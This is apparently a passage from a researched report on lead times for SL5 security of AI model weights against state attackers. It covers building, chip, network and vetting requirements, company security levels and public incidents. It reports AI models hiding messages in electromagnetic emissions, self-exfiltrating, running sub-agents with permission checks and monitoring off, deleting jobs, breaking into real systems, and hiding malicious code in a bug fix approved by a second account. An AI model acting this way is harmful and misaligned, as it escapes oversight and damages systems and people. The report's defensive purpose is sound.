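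By March 2026 the Task Force had a preliminary draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft is meant to make SL5 achievable by "2028/2029" and to let a company activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months for activation. The draft mainly covers requirements that companies must plan years in advance, such as buildings and hardware purchases, because keeping the 2028/2029 option open "requires starting now".

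| Source | Date of estimate | Stated time | What the time covers | Implied finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, citing RAND | February 2024 | As long as 5 years | Some of the research and development for SL5 | By early 2029 |
| RAND | Mid-2024 | 5 years, as an example | Development and deployment of critical measures | About mid-2029 |
| Nevo | 2025 | 2–3 years | Government priority and coordination | 2027–2028, with no date for SL5 |
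| Thiergart | May 2025 | 3 years, but needed in 1–2 | Option to deploy SL5 | May 2028, but needed by 2026–2027 |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | About 2–4 years | Option to reach SL5, with up to 6 months more to activate it | 2028 or 2029, in use by mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

### Whether the finish date has moved

At first glance, the estimated finish date for SL5 has hardly moved. Estimates from 2024 put it at about 2029, those from 2025 at 2028, and those from 2026 at 2028 or 2029. So far, SL5 has not followed the pattern of technologies that stay five years away for decades.

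The stability of these estimates is less reassuring because the dates refer to different achievements. RAND's five years included deployment, whereas the Task Force's date is for an option that a company would still have to decide to use and then spend up to six months activating. The Task Force's target also leaves room for delay. In May 2025 the goal was to have the option by May 2028. Ten months later the target was "2028/2029", which allowed for any date up to December 2029, 19 months after the original goal. The earlier end of the range has not moved, and the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* still gives 2028.

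Agreement between the sources is weak evidence too, because they are not independent. Nevo co-wrote the RAND study, from which the Task Force took its definition of SL5. Three senior security specialists contributed to both the study and the Task Force's standard: Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Vijay Bolina (formerly Google DeepMind) and Phil Venables (formerly Google Cloud). If this group shares a mistaken idea of how long such work takes, all the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

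The Task Force's date is a target for when it wants SL5 to be possible, whereas a forecast of 2028 would mean that SL5 will probably exist by then. Foresight's profile describes the Task Force's work as increasing the probability of protection by 2028, but does not estimate that probability. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI has automated AI research.

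That would be too late for the model the Task Force most wants to protect, since Thiergart and colleagues give an AI company close to fully automated AI research as a primary use case. If everything goes well, the option will exist on 1 January 2028, and a company that starts activating it immediately and takes three months would have SL5 working in April 2028. That is just after OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and after the 2027 date that Lifland and colleagues think likely. At the other end of the range, if the option exists in December 2029 and activation takes six months, SL5 would be working in mid-2030, still about a decade before Erdil's median date for full automation.

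Counting RAND's five years from the founding of the Task Force gives March 2030, and a programme that began in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2031. The Task Force's target is still plausible if its preparatory work replaces the early years of such a programme. But its standard was at version 0.1 in March 2026, less than two years before the start of the target period, and construction cannot safely proceed far ahead of a specification.

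Some open questions in the draft could also disrupt the schedule. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough without the government's help. They also want SL5 to stop sabotage through poisoned training data, and write that fully dealing with this threat will take breakthroughs in detecting such data. The timing of those breakthroughs cannot be planned. Ladish's claim that security needs no new science therefore holds better for theft than for sabotage, and a company could protect its weights from states before it could meet this part of the Task Force's standard.

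### Who gives the estimates

Most people who know enough to estimate the lead time have some stake in the answer. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's study, is chief executive of Irregular, a security company. Contributors to the Task Force's standard include executives of ZeroRISC (secure chip technology), Tinfoil (confidential computing for AI) and Fluidstack (AI data centres). Companies like these gain if customers believe that SL5 is necessary and achievable. Nevo was arguing for a large government programme, which is easier to justify if companies cannot achieve SL5 alone.

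Staff at AI companies have interests both for and against stricter security. A head of security may want a larger budget, while a research manager may not want to work on an isolated network. RAND found that the measures experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture most were also the most controversial at SL4 and SL5. The interviews cannot show whether the sceptics doubted that these measures would work or just did not want to work under them.

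The Task Force depends on the same companies to adopt its standard, and says that it takes competitive pressure and the speed of innovation into account. This gives it a reason to promise an early date and keep the requirements tolerable. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, and outsiders without them would mostly know less. But the estimates can't be checked against a finished project, because there isn't one. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could make full use of the most advanced AI models and also defend them against a highly capable state's priority operations.

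### How much security would be enough

Disagreement about what it takes to stop a state matters more than a difference of a year or two in the schedule. RAND found that its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over SL3 mostly on details, but disagreed about basic assumptions at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by such a state.

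These views imply very different lead times. If SL3 is enough, state-proof security takes only as long as SL3, and much of that work is on RAND's one-year list. If no level of security is enough, the lead time is infinite and the money would be better spent elsewhere. The five-year figure comes from people who think a state can be stopped, but only with much more than SL3.

The experts also disagreed about particular measures that affect how a company works. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Some thought that limiting how fast data can leave a protected system was extremely useful and hindered legitimate users little, while others thought it did not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

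RAND's experts agreed more about which measures belong on the list than about which ones matter most, and they differed most at the highest security levels. This makes it hard for a company in a hurry to build only the most important measures. If it shortens the SL5 programme by dropping the slowest parts, it will be guessing how much protection is left.

One way to shorten the lead time without relying on this guess is to limit what the system has to do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, and concludes that they "can be implemented today using proven technologies". In 2024, RAND called SL5 impossible for the time being, so this is a marked change, though the new conclusion applies to a narrower task. The facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends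 them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these limits make them unsuitable for most other uses.

"Today" here means that builders could start without waiting for new technology. RAND urged them to begin detailed design and prototyping, so designing, building and testing such a facility still lay ahead in August 2026. A company that used AI to automate its research would also need to protect the computers it uses to train new models, which a facility that only runs finished models would not do.

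## Which parts of state-proof security take years to build

The parts of SL5 take very different lengths of time to build, so a single lead time for the whole doesn't help much in deciding what to start first. A company could install some parts in an existing data centre within months. Others depend on chips that nobody sells yet, or on walls that an architect has to plan before construction begins. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues concentrates on the slow parts but gives no lead times for individual components, so readers have to infer them from the work involved.

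The design assumes the same attacker as the definition of state-proof security, about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Some defences will probably fail against such an attacker, so the design requires the chips to protect a model even when the attacker controls their host computer, and the limit on outgoing data to work even if nobody notices the theft.

### Isolated networks

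All work on protected models takes place on an air-gapped network. The network may extend to offices and several data centres if every site meets the same building rules and traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain every system that reads the weights directly, whether to train, run or fine-tune the model or to study its internal workings. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write code interactively inside it. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges, so they need not wait for a full human review.

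A company can disconnect a network quickly, but it needs longer to prepare to work without the connection. Engineers have to bring in every software update and dataset through a controlled entrance, and cut the software inside the enclaves to an amount that people can check. Nevo notes that the codebases of leading AI companies can run to billions of lines. A company can isolate an existing site this way, since most of the changes are to software, wiring and habits. Setting up a small enclave for one unreleased model will probably take months, while moving a whole research department behind an air gap could easily take more than a year.

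Training one model at several sites may be impossible under these rules. Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, no network may connect two enclaves directly, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives. Sites that train a model together normally exchange updates continually, but Thiergart and colleagues speculate that they might do so once a day by carrying drives between sites. They have not settled whether long-distance links could ever be safe enough to relax the rule against direct connections. If the links can't be made safe enough, the largest training runs will need one site with enough electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says that large AI data centres often need gigawatts of power, and that getting power and a grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States.

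### A cap on outgoing data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. This cap is the last defence for the weights because it still works if intruders have taken over the machines inside, and they cannot raise it with a stolen password.

The time needed to copy out a model's weights depends on their size and the transfer rate. For illustration, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. At 10 kilobytes a second they would take about 6.3 years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

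A thief might compress the weights first. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a copy with 4 bits per weight can work nearly as well and would take up half a terabyte.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for a compressed copy of 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |

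The cap would have to be about 8 kilobytes a second to protect the compressed copy for the two years in the definition of state-proof security. If ten enclaves each held the full 2 terabytes behind a 10-kilobyte-a-second cap, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under eight months. But a thief who could use only a tenth of the normal traffic without being detected would need ten times as long.

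Thiergart and colleagues want each company to derive its own limit from the size of its model and the threats it expects, and they list the actual thresholds among their open questions. They warn that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

Only some uses of a model meet that condition. A token of text takes about four bytes, so a cap of 10 kilobytes a second allows about 2,500 tokens a second. If AI agents doing research each wrote 50 tokens a second, and nine tenths of that was private reasoning that stayed in the enclave, the cap would allow about 500 agents. The draft standard recommends ways to send less data, such as removing a model's reasoning from its answers and sending summaries instead of raw results. The protected model could also send out only plans for experiments, which less capable models outside the enclave would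 carry out.

A public chat service could not operate under such a cap. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of a million people takes 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate an attacker could copy out the weights in under three hours. Such differences may partly explain why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about these caps.

The draft does not state how soon a company could fit a cap, but a company could probably install one at an existing site within months. The device can be as simple as the serial cables that once joined computers to modems, which typically carried no more than about 11 kilobytes a second. But a cap does little if data can leave by another route. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich point out in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that thieves can also use covert channels or the separate networks through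 which operators manage the machines. Closing those routes, and moving every job that needs the weights into the enclave, will take longer than fitting the cap.

The cap also doesn't stop anyone from carrying the weights out, since two terabytes fit on a drive the size of a stick of gum. Staff use drives for large transfers between enclaves, so they need an approved procedure for taking drives out of the building, which an insider could abuse. To guard against this, the draft requires two people for any operation on the weights, at least one of them from the most heavily vetted group.

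### Shielded buildings

The building rules come from the US government's standards for rooms where staff handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, sound-insulated barrier, without windows wherever safety codes allow. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, and power conditioning stops eavesdroppers from using the power line to work out what the machines are doing. People enter through two doors that open one at a time, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

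Shielding matters because computers give off electromagnetic signals that a well-equipped spy can read. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary these signals to send messages. They therefore require shielded cabinets inside the shielded building for the machines that handle protected models. The cabinets must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the full specification is necessary.

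A company can add fences, alarms, double doors and perhaps shielded cabinets to an existing site. Wrapping a continuous shield around a hall full of running machines is much harder, because every pipe and cable has to pass through it without letting signals out. The draft calls for builders to include the shielding in the original construction as far as practical. IAPS also found that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. When Nevo wrote, it was still unclear which government and commercial sites would suit conversion, and he wanted a feasibility study to find out.

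The best time to add shielding is before a company finalises the plans for its next data centre. Shielding may then add little delay, since the company has to wait for power, permits and construction anyway. If the final plans leave it out, the company has to convert the finished building or wait for the next one.

The draft also saves time by letting a company's own security chief, rather than a government accreditor, approve a site. It raises the question of whether such self-certification provides any meaningful assurance. If it does not, government accreditation would have to be added to the schedule.

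### Chips that protect themselves from their host

The accelerator, the specialised chip that trains and runs AI models, probably takes the longest to build. A host computer normally controls the accelerator and can read its memory, so an attacker who takes over the host can reach the weights. Under the SL5 design, the accelerator controls its own memory and stops the host from reading it. The chip decrypts incoming data internally and encrypts the results before the host can see them. It must also prove its identity with a built-in key, reject unsigned code, encrypt its traffic with neighbouring chips and resist physical attacks.

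Confidential computing on current chips does only part of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area of the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial products are not guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. They also have no defence against "composition attacks", in which an attacker runs permitted operations in a sequence that leaks the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to prevent composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, removes the owner's need to trust the host's processor and checks that tasks run in an approved order. A company could instead merge many small operations into larger blocks and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This needs no help from chip makers, but it complicates the company's own software.

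Most of the other features have to be in the chip's design before the final layout goes to the factory, and according to the draft they take years to develop. No software update can add them to a finished chip, so an existing site would have to replace its accelerators. Buyers cannot easily speed up development. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of existing standards by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that AI hardware comes from few vendors, which weakens customers' bargaining power. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be on sale in time.

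The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware for protecting weights where confidential computing is not secure enough, such as in highly sensitive national security work. A company that cannot wait for better chips has to rely more heavily on signed code, isolation and guards, and nobody knows how much less protection against a state that would give.

### Staff, suppliers and training data

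Vetting does not depend on the building, so a company can start with its current staff. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US security clearance form, and the company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

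Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always be in pairs. If an area has to be staffed around the clock, that takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and escorting repair technicians. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, and staffing a few such areas would use up that number.

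A private vetting programme could probably start within months. It might still miss a spy a government would catch, because companies cannot search government records. To get the government's help, Thiergart and colleagues suggest classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal powers, any of which could add years. They also do not know how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard, or how much monitoring California and Illinois law allows. Nevo thinks exceptions to employment law may be necessary and cites the rules for staff at US nuclear plants as a precedent.

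Supplier checks are hard to apply to equipment a company already owns. The company can X-ray and test important parts, but an attacker who modified a chip during manufacture could have installed a back door that bypasses every other defence. For new purchases, the draft requires a list of suppliers ranked by risk, inspections, tests on a sample of accelerators, and contracts that bind subcontractors to the same rules. It recommends more than one supplier for critical parts where the market offers a choice. A company can draw up the list within months, but changing suppliers takes longer. The Trusted Foundry programme, the government's scheme for secure chip manufacture, is open only to government contractors.

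Training data is also part of the supply chain, and attackers can poison it. Incoming text, images, code and other data would have to stay in a physically separate staging area until they passed automated screening, and people would review flagged items. Companies could set up such an area fairly quickly, but reliable detection still needs breakthroughs. Companies would therefore also have to record which version of the detector screened each item and recheck old data when detectors improve. By then, poisoned data may already have influenced a model.

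An AI system that tries to copy itself to outside computers or sabotage research is another kind of insider. Many defences against spies would also hinder it, but the first version of the standard includes none designed specifically for this threat.

### Sites that only run finished models

Even if SL5 needs new chips, the secure data centres RAND proposed in August 2026 for inference (running a trained model) need only proven technology, because they have a much easier job than the network in the draft standard. Each data centre is strictly divided into parts, with "data diodes", devices that let data pass in only one direction, between them. For the most important components, RAND recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a circuit or program meets its specification.

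Running a finished model suits this kind of isolation because questions and answers take up a few kilobytes and the same software can run unaltered for months. Training is harder to isolate because researchers keep changing their code and need to see what happened when they ran it. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that training moves enormous volumes of data between chips within a cluster, with no points where security staff could inspect it. Training runs also save regular checkpoints so they can resume after a fault, and each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model.

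Some of the simplicity comes from giving up convenience. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) plans a data centre to withstand attacks by a state, and starts by removing every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design is a custom system that tolerates delays and interruptions, with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly anyone on site. RAND, where Comer works, has similar restrictions in its August design. Comer and Young found limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre. This supports building a small special site from scratch over converting a large existing one.

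The two designs are therefore compatible, though they protect different activities. A secure inference site protects a model only after it arrives there. A state could steal the weights earlier from where the company trained them, or later from any other copy the company kept.

RAND's published summary gives neither a cost nor a construction time. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars is for full-scale facilities, and he gives no cost for the small inference pilots he wants first.

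### Research secrets outside the weights

None of these designs fully protects algorithmic insights, because people can memorize them and take them out of the building. These insights are valuable because better methods reduce the computing a model needs. RAND's July 2026 study of how to protect them cites evidence that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing for the same result. Stealing current methods could remove that disadvantage at once.

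RAND identified 44 ways to obtain insights, and the experts it consulted rated those that rely on people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference. A cap on outgoing data would not prevent such leaks, because an important idea may take up only a few lines. RAND's main remedy is dividing knowledge into compartments, so that no single employee or stolen laptop reveals everything.

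The first two of RAND's five security levels for insights are mostly ordinary good practice, and companies can probably start on the third today. The fifth has the longest lead times. It requires isolated facilities that can take years to build and accredit, travel restrictions, possibly living quarters on site, and separate purchasing channels for different compartments. It also bars anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

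RAND's experts disagreed about how much of this is worthwhile. Some from ordinary cybersecurity questioned the need for acoustic insulation and shielded rooms, while those from the intelligence services mostly thought them essential against states. RAND treats insight security as an addition to weight security, and accepts that a company might reasonably choose a high security level for its weights and a low one for its insights.

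### What official standards cover

A builder needs a specification, and the established ones do not fit. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains advanced models, and found that the standards were not designed for this purpose. It recommended starting from an existing standard and adding requirements for AI. Thiergart and colleagues did this a month later, using a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

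NIST published its own draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing, links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. The draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage). It leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. These include several of the slowest parts of SL5, and a company planning a site in 2026 could not get specifications for them from this draft. The draft is meant as a basis for later guidelines, and companies may use it voluntarily.

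A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND on a "RAND SL3 Standard", and others on SL5 and on a government framework for AI data centres. SL3 is not meant to stop a state. The European standards body ETSI has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

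The SL5 team is also working on the next version of its standard and guidance for implementing it, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* from MATS, a research training programme. According to a MATS staff profile, the team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres with leading AI companies. These prototypes could reveal which requirements are impractical before construction begins.

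### Lead times by component

Companies can work on most of these components at the same time, so the slowest essential one sets the finishing date. Table entries marked "Estimate" have no published figure and are judgements based on the kind of work involved.

| Component | Lead time | What sets it | Can an existing site add it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Months (estimate) | Closing other exits and moving work into the enclave | Yes, for models with low output |
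| Air gap and weight enclaves | Months for a small enclave, over a year for a whole research department (estimate) | Software changes and new working methods | Yes |
| Private vetting | Months to start (estimate) | Interviews, checks and employment law | Yes |
| Vetting with government help | Possibly years (estimate) | Contracts, agreements or new laws | Yes |
| Supplier checks | Months for a list and inspections, years to change some suppliers (estimate) | Contracts and the small number of vendors | Mostly for new purchases |
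| Screening of training data | Months for a staging area (estimate), no date for reliable detection | Unsolved research | Yes, but with inadequate detectors |
| Shielded building | Years, according to Thiergart and colleagues | Design, construction and power | Only in part |
| Self-protecting accelerators | Years, according to Thiergart and colleagues | Chip design and manufacture | Only by replacing the chips |
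| Secure inference site | No published figure | Detailed design, prototyping and construction | RAND's design is for a purpose-built site |
| Highest protection for insights | Years, according to RAND | Facilities, cleared staff and reorganisation | Only in part |

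## How secure AI companies are now, and how fast attackers improve

How long it takes to reach SL5 depends partly on where companies start. On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not states. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

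Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has examined the security of both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said protection against China would take much more. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. She thinks they could do a lot more and should be required to.

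The security measures that Rosen says AI companies lack overlap heavily with the draft SL5 standard. They include isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Rosen accepts that these measures could slow model development. She also wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist staff with the companies.

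Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact level, because an outside reviewer can't see unpublished defences or find out that a published one doesn't work. The true level could therefore be higher or lower than the reviews suggest. But the objection has little bearing on whether Anthropic could stop a state, because the company had already answered that question.

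### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. The company protects its model weights under a standard called ASL-3, which is part of its own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the report by the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the attackers that the standard covers: cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover states that combine several new zero-days in one attack, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could stop these attackers, though it was investing heavily to be able to.

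A company that doesn't defend against sophisticated insiders could fall short of SL3 for that reason alone, depending on what "sophisticated" means. SL3 requires protection against a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but not against one working for a foreign intelligence service.

When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Fifteen months later, it was applying the same standard to much more capable models. The newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes the company's weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

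The measures under that standard have become stricter than its name suggests. The August report lists ten, including limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access to the weights, and machines that run only approved programs. Attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the last of these is an SL4 measure. The limit on outgoing data only partly meets SL4, because Anthropic enforces it in the network and SL4 requires it in hardware. A company can therefore meet or partly meet some SL4 requirements and still miss some SL3 ones. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures, so outsiders can't tell how complete those measures are.

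Anthropic gave three reasons to expect protecting weights to get harder. First, it is renting and building more computing capacity, and its providers are not equally good at security. Second, attackers gain from better AI faster than defences mature. Third, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as companies close off easier ways of exploiting a model, such as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one.

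The models most worth stealing may be ones that the public never sees. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, "Model 2", that appears to be stronger than its best released model and that it does not plan to release. In a test, Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of past technical problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for the released model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Model 2 scores well below that, but a rival laboratory would already find it useful.

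### How far companies have moved since 2024

Ladish's talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most AI companies at SL2 to SL3 in early 2024, and an outsider's guess in May 2025 was about the same. If the December reviews are right, the leading companies gained at most one level in 34 months.

The range is too wide for a useful forecast. If AI companies were at SL2 in 2024, two more levels at the same pace would take until about August 2032. If they were halfway between SL2 and SL3, those two levels would take more than eleven years. If they were already at SL3, they have made no progress since then, and the method gives no date.

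Even this calculation treats the guesses as more reliable than they are. Different people made them about different groups of companies, mostly without inspecting the companies' security. SL4 and SL5 also demand far more than SL3, which biases the projection toward optimism, but a company can work on several levels at once, which biases it toward pessimism.

The comparison suggests, as Ladish had expected, that commercial incentives were not moving companies quickly towards SL5. It doesn't show that security teams achieved little, because attackers improve and staying at the same level takes work. A company that had changed nothing since 2024 would probably have slipped down the scale.

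### Lapses that became public

The known security incidents at AI companies mostly involved attackers far weaker than a state, and several involved no attacker at all. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured the system that publishes its website, which revealed Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual skill at cyberattacks. Later that month Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

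In April, an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, according to press reports summarised by attacksurfaceai. That day, Anthropic had launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model so that they could secure important software. The August risk report describes contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw in a platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. It is unclear whether this was the same incident. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which ended the access within 90 minutes. That was fast enough only because the contractors had used the model on Anthropic's systems and had not copied its weights.

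Detection was slow in other cases too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests run with the models' safeguards off. The break-ins happened because an outside firm had misconfigured the test environment. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for roughly three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Representative Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

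The August report contains a smaller example from inside the company. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off and without automated monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, but they couldn't detect the theft of model weights this way, because thieves would copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

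In September, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). They did so as part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Such programmes are good practice, but a company that invites attacks and discloses its failures will look worse than one that does neither, so the list of incidents is a poor guide to which company is safest. It is an even poorer guide to theft by states, which would probably stay secret if it succeeded.

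### What the companies promise about states

Neither company's policy commits it to stopping a top state by a particular date. Anthropic promises only that, by the time its models can automate AI research, it will have "moonshot" projects exploring ways to reach unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. According to an unofficial summary, learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic is cautious because it thinks it may be unable to meet its higher security standards alone, and it cites RAND's view that protection against states will need the government's help.

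According to its public roadmap, in May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its work on isolated networks from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the staff for a broader set of security improvements. Anthropic also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

By October, Anthropic had a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security. The team had looked at the systems that would take longest to adapt for air-gapped work and had run real workloads to measure the loss of productivity. It had not concentrated on the matching physical security. Anthropic also planned to run some finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", and had begun to use some of the necessary controls. This was faster progress than the scepticism in May implied, but the prototype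 tests working methods, and the buildings and chips are still to come.

Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of broader security improvements by 1 July 2027. It thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On these dates, such a system could exist several months before the improvements are finished. Anthropic also writes that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

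OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a stricter rule that requires extra security during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level or that OpenAI expects to reach it, even if the company never releases the model. Attacksurfaceai objects that the policy does not specify clearly, or at all, what the extra measures are and when they would be in place. This matters more now that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cyberattack. If the December reviews are right, any measures OpenAI added have not taken its security clearly past SL3.

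### Attacks are getting cheaper

The best public evidence on what those two models can do is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. This one imitated a company's hardened network, and its builders had not planted a way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

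The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real intruder would have to avoid detection, because a company that noticed the attack could disconnect machines. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI system can break into OpenAI for $168. It is better evidence of how fast models are improving. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this network, and the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

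Another of the institute's tests went wrong in July, when it ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, the AI agent picked the wrong target and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source program. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve the change. SL5 includes supplier checks because of attacks like this one, which have usually required patient and skilled people.

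Attacksurfaceai cites a UK government assessment that AI's abilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. Over a two-year security project, that would mean at least six doublings instead of three. Attacksurfaceai also reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that installed software updates once a month would have been well ahead of the typical attack in 2022 but would now be weeks behind it.

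On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre found that they used familiar methods, only faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

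Anthropic sees a similar trend among people who misuse its models for cyberattacks. The share it rates as medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in under a year, with most of the growth in the later stages of an attack, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines. These figures cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught, so better detection could explain part of the rise. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) argues that AI has its largest effect across the whole attack, letting fewer people carry it out faster and against more targets.

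Most of this evidence concerns ordinary attackers, so it bears more directly on SL2 and SL3 than on SL5. But on the same day as the *Financial Times* story, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either. If it is right, its relevance to SL5 depends on whether any of those networks were cut off from the internet.

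### How AI changes the road to SL5

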